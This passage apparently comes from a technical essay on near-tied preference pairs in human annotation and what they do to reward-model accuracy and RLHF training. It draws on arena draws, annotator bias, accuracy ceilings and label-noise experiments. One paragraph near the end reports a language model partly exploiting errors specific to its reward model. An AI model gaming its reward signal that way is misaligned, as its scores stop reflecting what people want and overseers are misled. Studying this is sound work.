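The counts are from a single scoring run. Both columns rise steadily, and on the closest pairs the scores predicted the human choice no better than chance. The annotators could mark ties, so the closest pairs in the table are ones where someone still picked a winner.

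Some of the disagreement on close pairs comes from the scoring model. Its score for the same slide varied by about three points from run to run, so a one-point lead in a single run often meant nothing. Averaging three runs improved the match in every row. The standards also differed. The rubric gave a quarter of its points to whether the slide was easy to edit, while the annotators mainly rewarded slides that looked like the original. For two of the five pairings of model and software, the annotators preferred the output of one workflow and the rubric scored the other higher. The match rate therefore depends on the size of the score gap, random variation in the scores and the difference in standards. The last two alone could not easily produce a rise as large as 47% to 87%, because neither has an obvious reason to depend so strongly on the score gap.

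Fan and colleagues report that two human annotators agreed 59% of the time and that the scoring model did better, with 72% overall. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 72% leaves out ties and the 59% probably includes cases in which one annotator picked a winner and the other called a tie. If 87% of people side with the model on the clearest pairs, two of them should agree with each other at least 77% of the time. The same calculation over all four rows gives at least 64% for people who express a clear preference, which is higher than the reported 59%.

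Most pairs were close in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 288 people online and gave each of them ten pairs of short arguments for banning single-use plastics, all written by one language model. Participants had to choose the more persuasive argument in each pair. The pairs came from a pool of 50, so each pair received about 58 forced choices.

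Two participants judging the same pair of outputs agreed 56.0% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, was 0.118, close to the 0.12 given by doubling the agreement rate and subtracting one. By the same formula as before, 56% agreement means that a typical pair split people about 67 to 33. These participants were members of the public judging persuasiveness, but their split and agreement rate were almost the same as those of the lawyers in JudgmentBench, who were experts judging technical work.

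The participants' majority choice matched the choice of a language model judge, GPT-5-mini, on 36 of the 50 pairs (72%). Bamberger and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of persuasion, which is a different cause from closeness in quality. Each participant saw each pair only once, so these figures can't separate differences in taste from uncertainty.

### Draws in chatbot arenas

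Public chatbot arenas, where users vote on answers from two anonymous models, provide much larger samples. Tang and colleagues used the 106,000 text comparisons mentioned earlier, which cover 55 models, as well as 24,000 comparisons of 13 models that search the web and 30,000 comparisons of 17 models that can read images. Users called a draw in 30% to 40% of the comparisons in each collection.

Those rates are close to the 31.5% for Llama 2 and ChatGPT. In ReFigBench, with models from 2026, ties made up at most 30% of the 4,270 annotations. These figures can't establish a trend over time because the tasks, kinds of rater and labels for a tie differ. They do show that raters who can call a tie do so on roughly a third of comparisons.

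Draws affect a leaderboard through the way it updates its scores. Many use the Elo system from chess or something close to it. After each comparison, model A's rating changes by

$$K(y - E_A),$$

where $E_A$ is the result expected from the current ratings, $y$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. If A's rating implies that it should score 0.75 on average and it draws, A loses $0.25K$ points and B gains the same amount. A draw therefore always brings the two ratings closer together, which makes sense if draws mean that the models are equally good.

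Suppose that A wins 75% of decided comparisons against B, but 35% of all comparisons are draws, however far apart the models are. A's average score is $0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.65 \times 0.75 = 0.66$, so its Elo lead settles at about 117 points. Without the draws, it would be 191. Frequent draws can therefore make two models look much closer on a leaderboard than their wins and losses suggest. If users start to call draws more often, the top scores can bunch together even if the models' records in decided comparisons stay the same.

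Tang and colleagues tested whether ratings predict future results better when draws don't change them. They went through each collection in chronological order, predicting each result, including draws, from the ratings so far and then updating the ratings. Across four rating systems, skipping the updates for draws improved accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the system. With a Bradley-Terry rating on the search collection, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates chosen at random hardly changed accuracy, so the gain didn't come from using less data. The gain was small but appeared in 11 of the 12 combinations of rating system and collection.

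A draw is poor evidence that two models are equally good overall, because draws depend more on the question than on how close the models' ratings are. The easiest and most objective questions produced the most draws, and the most subjective questions produced fewer. Draw rates didn't differ significantly between questions of medium and high difficulty.

Draws could still become more common as models improve, because more questions become easy for all of them, including some that once separated good models from weak ones. Tang and colleagues didn't test this. Their difficulty ratings come from one point in time, and a proper test would involve following the same questions over several generations of models.

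If only the very easiest questions produce extra draws, Meta's move from simple to complex prompts should have made the "negligibly better / unsure" label slightly less common, if anything, but the label became more common. This makes it less likely that the harder prompts explain the trend by bringing the answers closer in quality, though they may still have made the answers harder to judge.

### The gap between two models and the gap between two responses

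Because a model's rating is an average, it may reveal little about one pair of responses. To see how little, let $\Delta$ be the difference between two models' average quality. The gap for one particular pair is then

$$d = \Delta + v,$$

where $v$ varies from question to question and from one sampled answer to the next.

If $v$ varies a lot, the models' average difference has little effect on how often users call a tie. Under the Rao-Kupper model with the earlier threshold of 0.5, if $v$ follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, two equally good models would tie in about 15% of comparisons. If one model led by 1 on average, it would win about two thirds of the decided comparisons, and the tie rate would be about 14%. If every pair had exactly the average gap, the same lead would lower the tie rate from 24% to 20%. The observed data look more like the case where $v$ varies a lot,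 because draws were only slightly rarer between models with very different ratings.

With Bradley-Terry ratings, Tang and colleagues picked the winner correctly in 61% of decided text conversations, 65% of search comparisons and 70% of image comparisons. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Some of the errors must come from users who choose inconsistently, but much of the outcome depends on the particular question and answers.

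ReFigBench allows another check because it has a score for each response. Only 11 of the 45 pairings of its ten configurations differ by 10 points or more in average score. If each pair of slides differed by exactly the gap between their configurations' averages, and annotators saw every pairing equally often, about 24% of their comparisons would have a gap that large. The actual share was at least 29%, and 42% among comparisons with a clear preference. Random variation in the scoring raises both shares, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference.

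Two responses sampled from the same model have an average quality gap of zero by definition, but an annotator may still find one much better than the other. Most pairs in a labelling round come from successive versions of a model. Even if these versions are only a few points apart on the leaderboard, their pairs will include some wide gaps in quality as well as many near-ties.

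## What decides a choice between two good responses

When two responses are nearly tied, the annotator has no clear reason to prefer either, but a forced choice requires her to pick one. Touvron and colleagues say that such choices are hard for a reward model to learn because they depend on annotators' subjectivity and on "nuanced details". Uncertainty, personal taste, length, layout, the order on the screen and unnoticed errors can all affect the choice. A developer needs to know which of these influences cancel out when more people label the same pair.

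Adding annotators averages out their random errors, but not a bias they all share. Suppose careful readers would favour response A by a gap of 0.25. One annotator then picks A 56% of the time, and a majority of 45 annotators picks it about 80% of the time. If response B is longer and every annotator favours longer answers by 0.5, B now leads by 0.25, and the majority of 45 picks B about 80% of the time. With a thousand labels, the majority would almost always pick B. The labels can't reveal this bias, because the quality gap measures what the average annotator prefers, for whatever reason.

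### Changing one's mind

The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose between two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. The same model wrote both answers, but it had notes about the participant's life and habits for only one of them. Participants could mark either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two "about the same".

The ten returning participants took the retest after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases they had first marked "much better" (74%) and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59%).

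These samples are small. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.59 \times 0.41}{29} + \frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{46}} \approx 0.11,$$

so the 15-point difference has a 95% interval from about −7 to +37 points. It doesn't exceed sampling error. The interval also treats the 75 judgements as independent, although they came from only ten people, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. A study would need roughly 150 pairs of each kind to detect a difference of this size reliably. The direction is at least the expected one, because a stronger felt preference takes a larger fluctuation to reverse.

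The rate for slight preferences is uncertain, with an interval from about 41% to 74%. Participants in the whole study called a tie 18% of the time, and someone who did the same but otherwise chose at random would pick the response she had preferred earlier 41% of the time. The slight preferences could therefore have been anything from almost random to as consistent as the strong ones.

The result for strong preferences is more informative. In 12 of 46 cases, people who had called one answer much better didn't prefer it three days later. The sample is small, but the true share is probably at least 16%. A language model had screened the pairs for substantial differences, so the two answers weren't near-copies. The participants had asked the questions themselves, so misread requests can't explain the changes. But some questions concerned plans for that day or week, such as when to work on a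 presentation due the next afternoon, and the answers may look different once the deadline has passed.

Fluctuations like these are random error, and more labels average them out. Asking the same person again averages out only her own fluctuations, not her lasting taste, so a developer who can afford two labels per pair is better off asking two people.

### Different tastes and different readings of the request

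*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined why annotators disagreed in two open datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 response pairs and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the difference between the two ratings as the preference. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly, which was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

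They then read samples of the divided pairs and recorded what seemed to have caused each disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
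| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| How technical the answer should be | 10% | 10% |

Annotators also disagreed about refusals, either over whether the model should have declined or over which of two refusals was better. Some requests are ambiguous, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One response describes itself as a robust, scalable database server, while the other prints a server's prompt and waits for a command. An annotator who imagines a programmer testing commands will prefer the second response, and one who imagines a child playing a game may prefer the first.

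Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, and that treating them as noise is a mistake. Their evidence supports this only in part. Four annotators with identical tastes would also disagree often. At a quality gap of 1, where each picks the better response 73% of the time, at least one would dissent on 71% of pairs. The 39% disagreement in MultiPref could therefore arise without any difference in taste. And when a divided pair has one long and one short answer, a reader can't tell whether the annotators had firm views on length or hesitated and chose at random. Three of the researchers separately labelled the causes on 50 new pairs from each dataset and reached a kappa of just under 0.6, which is moderate agreement.

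The best evidence for lasting differences between annotators is the 11% of MultiPref pairs in which one annotator found A significantly better and another found B significantly better. Hesitation alone should seldom produce strong preferences in both directions. The corresponding share in HelpSteer2 is 15%, but there a strong preference means a two-point difference between separate ratings, so a single careless rating can create one. Only a measure of test-retest agreement could settle how much of the disagreement comes from taste.

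Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected far more labels per pair in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 50 open-ended prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, chose ten response pairs for each, and had 25 people judge every pair. The annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their labels were spread almost evenly over all the possible answers. The paper measures this spread by entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same label and highest when all labels are equally common. The labels included the strength of the preference, so two people who both prefer A, one strongly and one weakly, probably add to the entropy even though they agree on the winner.

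Even 25 labels leave much doubt about people's preference within a single pair. A vote of 15 to 10 is compatible with an evenly split population and with one in which 79% prefer the winner.

Jiang and colleagues also compared average human ratings with scores from language models, reward models and AI judges. The correlation was lower among responses of similar quality and among those that people disagreed about most. They interpret this as a weakness of the models, but selecting similar responses lowers any such correlation because it removes the large differences that are easiest to get right. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an error with the same standard deviation as the quality. Its correlation with quality is 0.71. Among responses whose quality has half that standard deviation, the same errors reduce the correlation to 0.45. Some of the drop they found must come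 from this effect.

Differences in taste average out if the developer draws a new annotator at random for each label, and more annotators then give a better estimate of the average opinion. In a small fixed team, they may not. If people split evenly between preferring brief and thorough answers, about a third of randomly chosen ten-person teams will have at least seven members with the same preference, and those teams' labels will lean that way however many pairs they label. Differences in how annotators read an ambiguous request have the same effect, but the developer can do more about them, either by writing guidelines that settle the reading or by letting annotators write their own prompts, as Meta did.

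Labels that keep only the majority's choice don't show when annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on such labels and found that the models favoured one response about as decisively on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Training on every annotator's label separately didn't solve this.

### Length and layout

Two answers to the same prompt often have much the same content, so the annotator has little to go on except how each is written. Jiang and colleagues claimed that language models in general produce strikingly similar answers to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the evidence for this claim, though not the human ratings. Jiang and colleagues counted two answers as converging if their text-similarity score exceeded 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues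 found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs expressing different ideas also pass that threshold, because they respond to the same prompt. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity.

Their data contain an extreme example. They asked 15 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. In about 65% of random pairs of these answers, both would use the river, and an annotator would be judging little more than wording and length. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, so most prompts leave more to choose between.

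Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how much length and language matter to judges compared with accuracy. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. The answers were about 100 or 50 words long, with or without planted factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. They paired every version with every other in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons, and recruited 377 crowd workers to judge them. Twenty people with a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the comparisons. Both groups could choose a tie.

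Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings. The table converts some of them into each correct answer's expected average score, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| 100-word correct answer, against a 50-word correct answer | 67% | 68% |
| 100-word correct answer, against one of equal length with bad grammar | 61% | 58% |
| 100-word correct answer, against one of equal length with about three major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
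| 50-word correct answer, against a 100-word answer with about three major factual errors | 42% | 69% |

The crowd workers penalised an answer more for being short than for containing three major errors, and on average preferred a long wrong answer to a short correct one. The experts cared about length just as much but also caught many of the errors. The experts' ratings are rough because they come from only 200 comparisons spread over 12 versions.

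The same features influence choices between answers from much newer models. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fitted a statistical model to 291 pairs in which participants had called one answer "much better". Among its 12 features, the number of headings and the relative length had the largest weights. Between otherwise evenly matched answers, one standard deviation more headings would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 66%, and the same increase in relative length would raise it to about 64%. Layout and length are therefore associated with strong preferences too. They may matter even more when the content gives no reason to choose, but the study didn't test that.

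Length is hard to separate from quality, as the lawyers' choices in *JudgmentBench* showed. People also differ over length, as the table of causes from Zhang and colleagues shows, and these differences behave like any other difference in taste. But the average annotator prefers longer answers, which is a consistent bias to the extent that length isn't what the user wants. More labels make that preference easier for the reward model to learn.

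### Position on the screen

Suppose an annotator favors whichever response she reads first by 0.5 in log-odds. If responses A and B are equally good, A wins 62% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second. If A is better by 3 on the same scale, it wins 97% of the time when it comes first and 92% when it comes second. Reading order changes the result far more often in close pairs, where the difference in quality is too small to outweigh it.

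In Wu and Aji's study, the human experts favoured the second answer. For the crowd workers, Wu and Aji report almost no bias in one place and a notable preference for the first answer in another. They didn't examine whether order mattered more when the answers were close.

Evidence on this question comes from AI judges, not people. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, gave 15 AI judges pairs of answers, then swapped the order and asked again. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, GPT-4o changed its choice of the better answer on 24% of pairs after the swap. These changes weren't random, because GPT-4o almost always gave the same verdict when it saw an identical prompt.

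Judges were more consistent when the quality gap was wide, as the theory predicts, but the finding is partly circular because Shi and colleagues measured the gap from the judges' own verdicts. For each task, they calculated how far a model's win rate against a fixed opponent was from 50%, counting every pair with a changed verdict as a tie. On MT-Bench, where judges had no tie option, a judge that changed its verdict on 40% of pairs could give a model clear wins on at most 60%. With the other 40% counted as half wins, the win rate could be at most 80% and the gap at most 0.3. An inconsistent judge therefore could not produce a large measured gap, whatever the true difference in quality. Measuring the gap another way, for instance with human judgments or checkable answers, would give a fairer test.

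Position bias is easier to correct than length bias. If the interface shuffles the order of the two responses for each annotator, each response gets the favored position about half the time, so the bias becomes random error that averages out with more labels. Shuffling doesn't correct length bias, because the longer response is longer in either position.

### Errors the annotator doesn't see

A pair can look like a near-tie when one answer contains a serious mistake that annotators don't check for. In Wu and Aji's table, the correct answer scored only 59% among crowd workers against an equally long answer with about three major factual errors. The errors weren't all subtle, and one answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, also from 2023, reports that overall preference scores under-represent factual accuracy, and gives preliminary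 evidence that training on such scores makes a model's answers more assertive.

Later studies suggest that non-experts struggle with finer judgements even when asked for them directly. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared how well people and language models mark passages with particular faults, such as factual errors or propaganda techniques. The researchers checked 108 annotations by people and judged only 45% of them correct, although the crowd workers had passed a qualification task. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers found strong examples of one empathic skill in 50% of a set of conversations, while experts found them in 20%. If annotators give top marks that freely, they will see near-ties in many pairs that experts would separate. Neither study had people choose between two strong responses from current models,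 so this evidence is indirect.

More labels help with hidden errors only if the annotators who miss the error have no preference between the answers. In the wine stain example, one answer recommends a product that damages cotton. If 5% of annotators know this and choose the sound answer, and the rest pick at random, the sound answer gets 52.5% of the votes. A developer would then need about 280 labels for the majority to be right 80% of the time.

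If the harmful answer also reads better, and 60% of the annotators who miss the error prefer it, it wins the vote when fewer than a sixth of all annotators know about the product. Adding labels from the same kind of annotator then makes the wrong result more certain. The developer needs annotators who know the subject, or who have the time and instructions to look it up.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested AI judges on pairs of answers to mathematics problems, with exactly one correct answer in each pair. When the correct answer came from the weaker model, the judges' performance was often below 20%. The researchers suspect that stronger models write more convincingly even when they are wrong. This is again a consistent bias, so collecting more verdicts from the same judge would not remove it.

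Agreement rates don't reveal these errors either. Zhang and colleagues could attribute 14% and 24% of the disagreements in their two samples to errors because some annotators reacted to an error and others didn't. If nobody notices a mistake and the flawed answer reads better, the annotators may agree, and a search for disagreements will miss the mistake.

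## How close pairs limit the accuracy of a reward model

Suppose 60 of every 100 annotators would pick answer A about the wine stain, and the developer records one annotator's choice. A reward model that scores A higher matches that choice 60% of the time, and one that scores B higher matches it 40% of the time. No reward model can average more than 60% accuracy on pairs like this one, because the two answers don't show which annotator labeled them.

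### The ceiling on accuracy

If a share $p$ of annotators would pick A, the best possible accuracy on the pair is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. With one label per pair, the ceiling for a whole test set is the average of this quantity:

$$\text{ceiling} = \text{average of } \max(p,\, 1-p).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model's accuracy ceiling is 88% if every pair has a quality gap of 2, 73% at a gap of 1 and 56% at a gap of 0.25. A reward model can score above the ceiling by chance on a small test set, since accuracy measured on 1,000 pairs typically differs from its long-run value by about 1.5 percentage points. A model that was also given the annotator's identity could exceed the ceiling without relying on chance, by learning that person's preferences.

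A developer doesn't know $p$, but a second label on each pair narrows down the ceiling. If two annotators agree on a share $A_o$ of the pairs, then

$$A_o \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A_o-1}}{2}.$$

The lower limit holds because the agreement rate on a pair, $p \times p + (1-p)\times(1-p)$, is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. The ceiling reaches the upper limit only when annotators split in the same proportion on every pair. At 70% agreement, the ceiling lies between 70% and 82%. If every pair in a batch has a gap of 1.5, the ceiling is 82%. If half the pairs have a gap of 3 and the rest have none, the ceiling is 73%, although annotators agree about 70% of the time in both batches.

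A reward model can therefore match people's choices more often than people match each other's, because its scores don't change when it sees the same comparison again. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared labels from Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons. The two groups agreed about 63% of the time, and the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. In ReFigBench, people agreed with each other 59% of the time, which means a judge could match their choices at most 71% of the time. The AI judge's 72% is therefore another sign that the 59% and 72% figures cover different comparisons.

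The accuracy ceiling also depends on how many people label each test pair. Suppose 60% of people prefer output A and 40% prefer output B. If the test label is the majority choice of five annotators, it will be A 68% of the time. With 25 annotators, it will be A 85% of the time.

Careless annotation lowers the ceiling on a reward model's accuracy. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who considers a share $\eta$ of the pairs properly and guesses at random on the rest. A ceiling of $c$ then becomes $\tfrac12 + \eta\,(c - \tfrac12)$, so an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs lowers a ceiling of 75% to 70%.

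Liu and colleagues also estimated $p$ for the pairs in four preference datasets. In PKU most values were close to one half, in HelpSteer and Ultra most preferences were vague, and in Skywork most were clear. A perfect reward model would therefore score much higher on Skywork than on PKU. For some datasets the estimates came from an existing reward model. Its probability can be near one half because it fails to distinguish two responses that people can tell apart.

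### Llama 2's accuracy by strength of preference

Meta's 2023 reward models are far from current, but Touvron and colleagues reported the models' accuracy separately for each preference strength. They tested the helpfulness model on Meta's own held-out helpfulness pairs and the safety model on Meta's held-out safety pairs.

| Annotator's label | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
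| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The 54.7% could have two causes, and both could apply at once. Annotators may have chosen almost at random on these pairs, in which case a perfect reward model would also score about 55%. The responses may also have differed in ways that most people would notice and the reward model missed.

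Grouping pairs by the annotator's own confidence label makes accuracy harder to interpret. An annotator marks her choice "unsure" when the difference she feels at that moment is small, which can happen even when the pair is not close. Suppose every pair has a quality gap of 1, so that 73% of annotators prefer A, and annotators mark "unsure" whenever the difference they feel is within 0.5 of zero. Then 56% of the "unsure" choices favor A, compared with 77% of the rest. A perfect reward model would score only 56% on the "unsure" choices, even though none of the pairs was a near-tie.

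Repeated labels would show whether a reward model's low accuracy on "unsure" pairs comes from near-ties or from a weak model. The developer takes the pairs that the first annotator marked "unsure" and has two more people label each one from scratch. If the pairs are near-ties, the new labels will agree with each other about 50% of the time, and the reward model will match them about as often. If the quality gaps are about 1 in log-odds, the new labels will agree 61% of the time, and a good reward model will match them 73% of the time. If the new labels agree 61% of the time but the reward model matches only 55% of them, the reward model is probably weak. About 160 pairs are usually enough to tell 61% agreement from 50%.

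The two new labels have to come from different people. Liu and colleagues propose estimating how often an annotator guesses by giving her some pairs twice. They show that this needs fewer checks than comparing her labels with an expert's, especially when most pairs are close. But they assume that a careful annotator nearly always repeats her choice. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned, they chose the same side again in only 59% of the cases they had first marked "slightly better". A careful annotator who labels a batch of near-ties could therefore look like one who guesses.

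### How the mix of pairs changes the average

A reward model's overall accuracy is an average over strong and weak preferences, so it depends on the share of each in the test set. The next table applies Llama 2's four helpfulness accuracies to two test sets with invented shares.

| Annotator's label | Accuracy | Share in an early test set | Share in a late test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 30% | 10% |
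| Better | 67.5% | 30% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 30% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 15% | 40% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **67.9%** | **61.7%** |

The same reward model's average accuracy falls by 6.2 points, from 67.9% on the early test set to 61.7% on the late one. A new reward model that was one point more accurate on every label would score 62.7% on the late set, and a developer who compared that with the old 67.9% would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse. A team that tests each new reward model on the newest pairs could easily make this mistake, since annotators at Meta marked more pairs as close from batch to batch.

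Removing close pairs from the test set raises the average in the same way. The average on the late test set is 66.4% without the pairs marked "unsure" and 71.9% without those marked "unsure" or "slightly better".

Meta's figures show the mix effect. The safety model was more accurate than the helpfulness model on every label, by 14 points on the strongest, but its average was only 1.3 points higher. If the safety test set had had the same mix of the four labels as the helpfulness test set, the safety model would have averaged at least 68%, whatever that mix was. It averaged 64.5%, so the safety test set must have contained a larger share of weak preferences.

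Meta held out 1,000 test examples from every weekly batch, regardless of its size. The last three batches hold 45% of all the comparisons but supplied only about a fifth of the test examples. The test therefore gives more weight than the full collection does to the early weeks, when clear preferences were more common. The average accuracy would probably have been lower than 63.2% if the test pairs had been drawn in proportion to batch size.

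Differences between datasets can be larger still. The same helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's helpfulness pairs, 72.0% on Anthropic's, 75.5% on OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and 80.0% on a Stanford dataset of human preferences. It scored lowest on Meta's pairs even though Meta had trained it mostly on its own comparisons. The model may have scored about nine points higher on Anthropic's pairs partly because Bai and colleagues left out every comparison in which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest available preference, while Meta kept such comparisons. The two responses in a pair may also have differed more from each other in the older datasets.

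Two reported accuracies are comparable only if they come from the same test pairs, or if both papers give enough detail to adjust for the difference. If each paper reports the accuracy and number of pairs for each preference-strength label, a reader can recompute both averages for the same mix of strong and weak preferences. Each paper also has to report whether it dropped ties or weak preferences, how many people labelled each pair and how it combined their labels. It should give the rate at which annotators agreed on the same pairs, since an accuracy of 63% would be close to the best possible where people agree 55% of the time and mediocre where they agree 80%. Accuracy also depends on which models wrote the responses, because a reward model usually does worse on responses unlike those it was trained on.

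### When both responses score high

To measure accuracy when both responses are good, Bai and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the reward model scored both responses above a threshold. Accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three causes: telling sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the training data contained few very good answers, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores.

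The third cause applies even to a perfect reward model. If scores follow a bell curve and both responses come from the upper half, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores shrinks by 40%. If both come from the top sixth, it shrinks by 55%. Bai and colleagues don't separate the three causes, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from a lower maximum achievable accuracy, and part may come from the reward model's own errors.

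A second comparison in the same work uses responses from three successively better sources. The first was a language model with no training on comparisons. The second used the same kind of model but kept only the answer that an early reward model scored highest, usually out of 16. The third was a series of models trained by reinforcement learning and updated roughly weekly. A reward model trained on data from all three was 74% accurate on held-out pairs from the first source, 70% on the second and 67% on the third. If the reward model had reached the accuracy ceiling each time, those rates would correspond to typical gaps of about 1.05, 0.85 and 0.71.

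Less data may explain some of this decline, because the third source supplied only 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, compared with 44,000 and 52,000 from the first two. But leaving out the weakest preferences probably made the decline look smaller. If annotators gave more weak preferences on the better responses, including those pairs would have lowered the third figure most.

A reward model can also be badly calibrated, meaning that its scores imply the wrong probabilities. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident. They say that calibration gets worse at higher scores, but the plot they cite sorts pairs by the difference between the two scores, not by how high the scores are.

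Better evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers split the comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained a language model to raise its score from the first. Early on, the two reward models scored the language model's answers nearly the same. Later, the first scored them higher than the second did, so the language model was partly exploiting errors specific to the first. Such errors matter more when the answers are all good, because a small error can outweigh a small real difference.

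The closest counterpart for 2026 models is ReFigBench, which used an AI judge instead of a reward model. Fan and colleagues sorted pairs by the difference between the two scores, not by how high the scores were, so their result bears only on the third cause. Without the pairs whose scores differed by 10 points or more, the judge's accuracy would have been 62% instead of 72%. If future agents all produced slides that scored within 10 points of each other, the same judge's measured accuracy would be about 10 percentage points lower.

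### What wrong labels do to the trained language model

Reward model accuracy matters because developers use its scores to train a language model. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measures how much worse the trained model performs when a known share of the labels is wrong.

The experiments covered two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and assistant dialogue. For each task, an 11-billion-parameter reward model was trained on real preferences, and its scores were treated as the truth. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight responses to each prompt, which were grouped into four pairs. The pairs were then labelled using the true scores, with errors introduced in one of three ways. The first flipped a fixed share of labels at random. The second chose the winner with the Bradley-Terry probability, after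 dividing the score gap by a constant $\gamma$. The third added normally distributed error to each score before comparing them.

Finally, they trained the small model on these labels with DPO and counted how often its responses had higher true scores than the untrained version's. Below 30% wrong labels, adding ten percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time with 45% of the labels wrong, but it won less than half with completely random labels, so training on those made it worse. The three kinds of error lowered the win rate by about the same amount at the same error rate.

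The second kind of error also shows what happens when quality gaps shrink. Dividing every gap by $\gamma$ changes the labels in the same way as making all the responses $\gamma$ times closer in quality. The win rate depends only on which response is truly better, and the division doesn't change that. Gao and colleagues list the $\gamma$ that produces each error rate, so their list gives the number of labels that would be wrong if the gaps in their data were smaller. The figures below interpolate between their values and assume that the true scores are calibrated.

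| Size of the gaps | Wrong labels, summaries | Wrong labels, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| As in the experiment | 21% | 29% |
| Half as large | 32% | 38% |
| A quarter as large | 40% | 43% |

Training could tolerate the errors at the original gap sizes. When the gaps are a quarter as large, both tasks reach the range where each additional error does the most harm. A single label per pair is still correct more often than not, but the developer needs far more pairs, or more labels on each, to get the same improvement. Discarding the closest pairs helped against the second and third kinds of error, but not against random flips.

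The experiment's label errors don't favour long answers or attractive layouts, but the average annotator does. Real labels on near-ties can therefore bias the language model as well as slow its progress. The reward model that defined the correct labels also judged the final model, so the win rate can't reflect anything that reward model fails to measure. The models were also small, even for 2024.

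Gao and colleagues also use "noise" more broadly in their survey of earlier work. They put the noise in labels from Meta's reward models at 35.5% to 36.8%, which is 100% minus the models' accuracies of 64.5% and 63.2%. But even a perfect reward model would disagree with some individual human labels on close pairs, so part of this noise reflects disagreement among people rather than mistakes by the reward model. One therefore can't look up 36% on their curve to predict how well a model trained with Meta's scores would do.

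Liu and colleagues reprint the curve to argue that companies should monitor their annotators. They add that it is unclear exactly how annotation quality affects the finished model, partly because developers pool each annotator's labels with those of many others.

### Which pairs matter most

Touvron and colleagues maintain that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model, and there is a good argument for this. If a reward model misorders two answers with a gap of 0.1, learning from the mistake does almost no harm to the language model. If the reward model prefers an answer that recommends hot water for the wine stain, the harm is large. On this view, 54.7% accuracy on pairs with the weakest label is not a great concern.

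The argument weakens once the language model rarely writes a bad answer. When Meta kept the highest-scoring of several answers to a prompt, the candidates came from one model, so the gain depends on how well the reward model can rank answers of similar quality. Suppose the quality of the candidates follows a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, and the reward model adds an independent error with standard deviation $e$. The expected improvement over a randomly chosen candidate is

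$$m_K \times \frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

where $m_K$ is the expected value of the largest of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.54 when $K$ is 10.

If the candidates' spread in quality $s$ and the reward model's error $e$ are both 1, picking the best of ten gains 1.09. Halving the spread without changing the errors reduces the gain to 0.34. Halving the errors would raise the gain by 27% in the first case and by 58% in the second. Accuracy on small differences therefore matters more, relative to the total gain, as the answers get closer, even though each difference is worth less.

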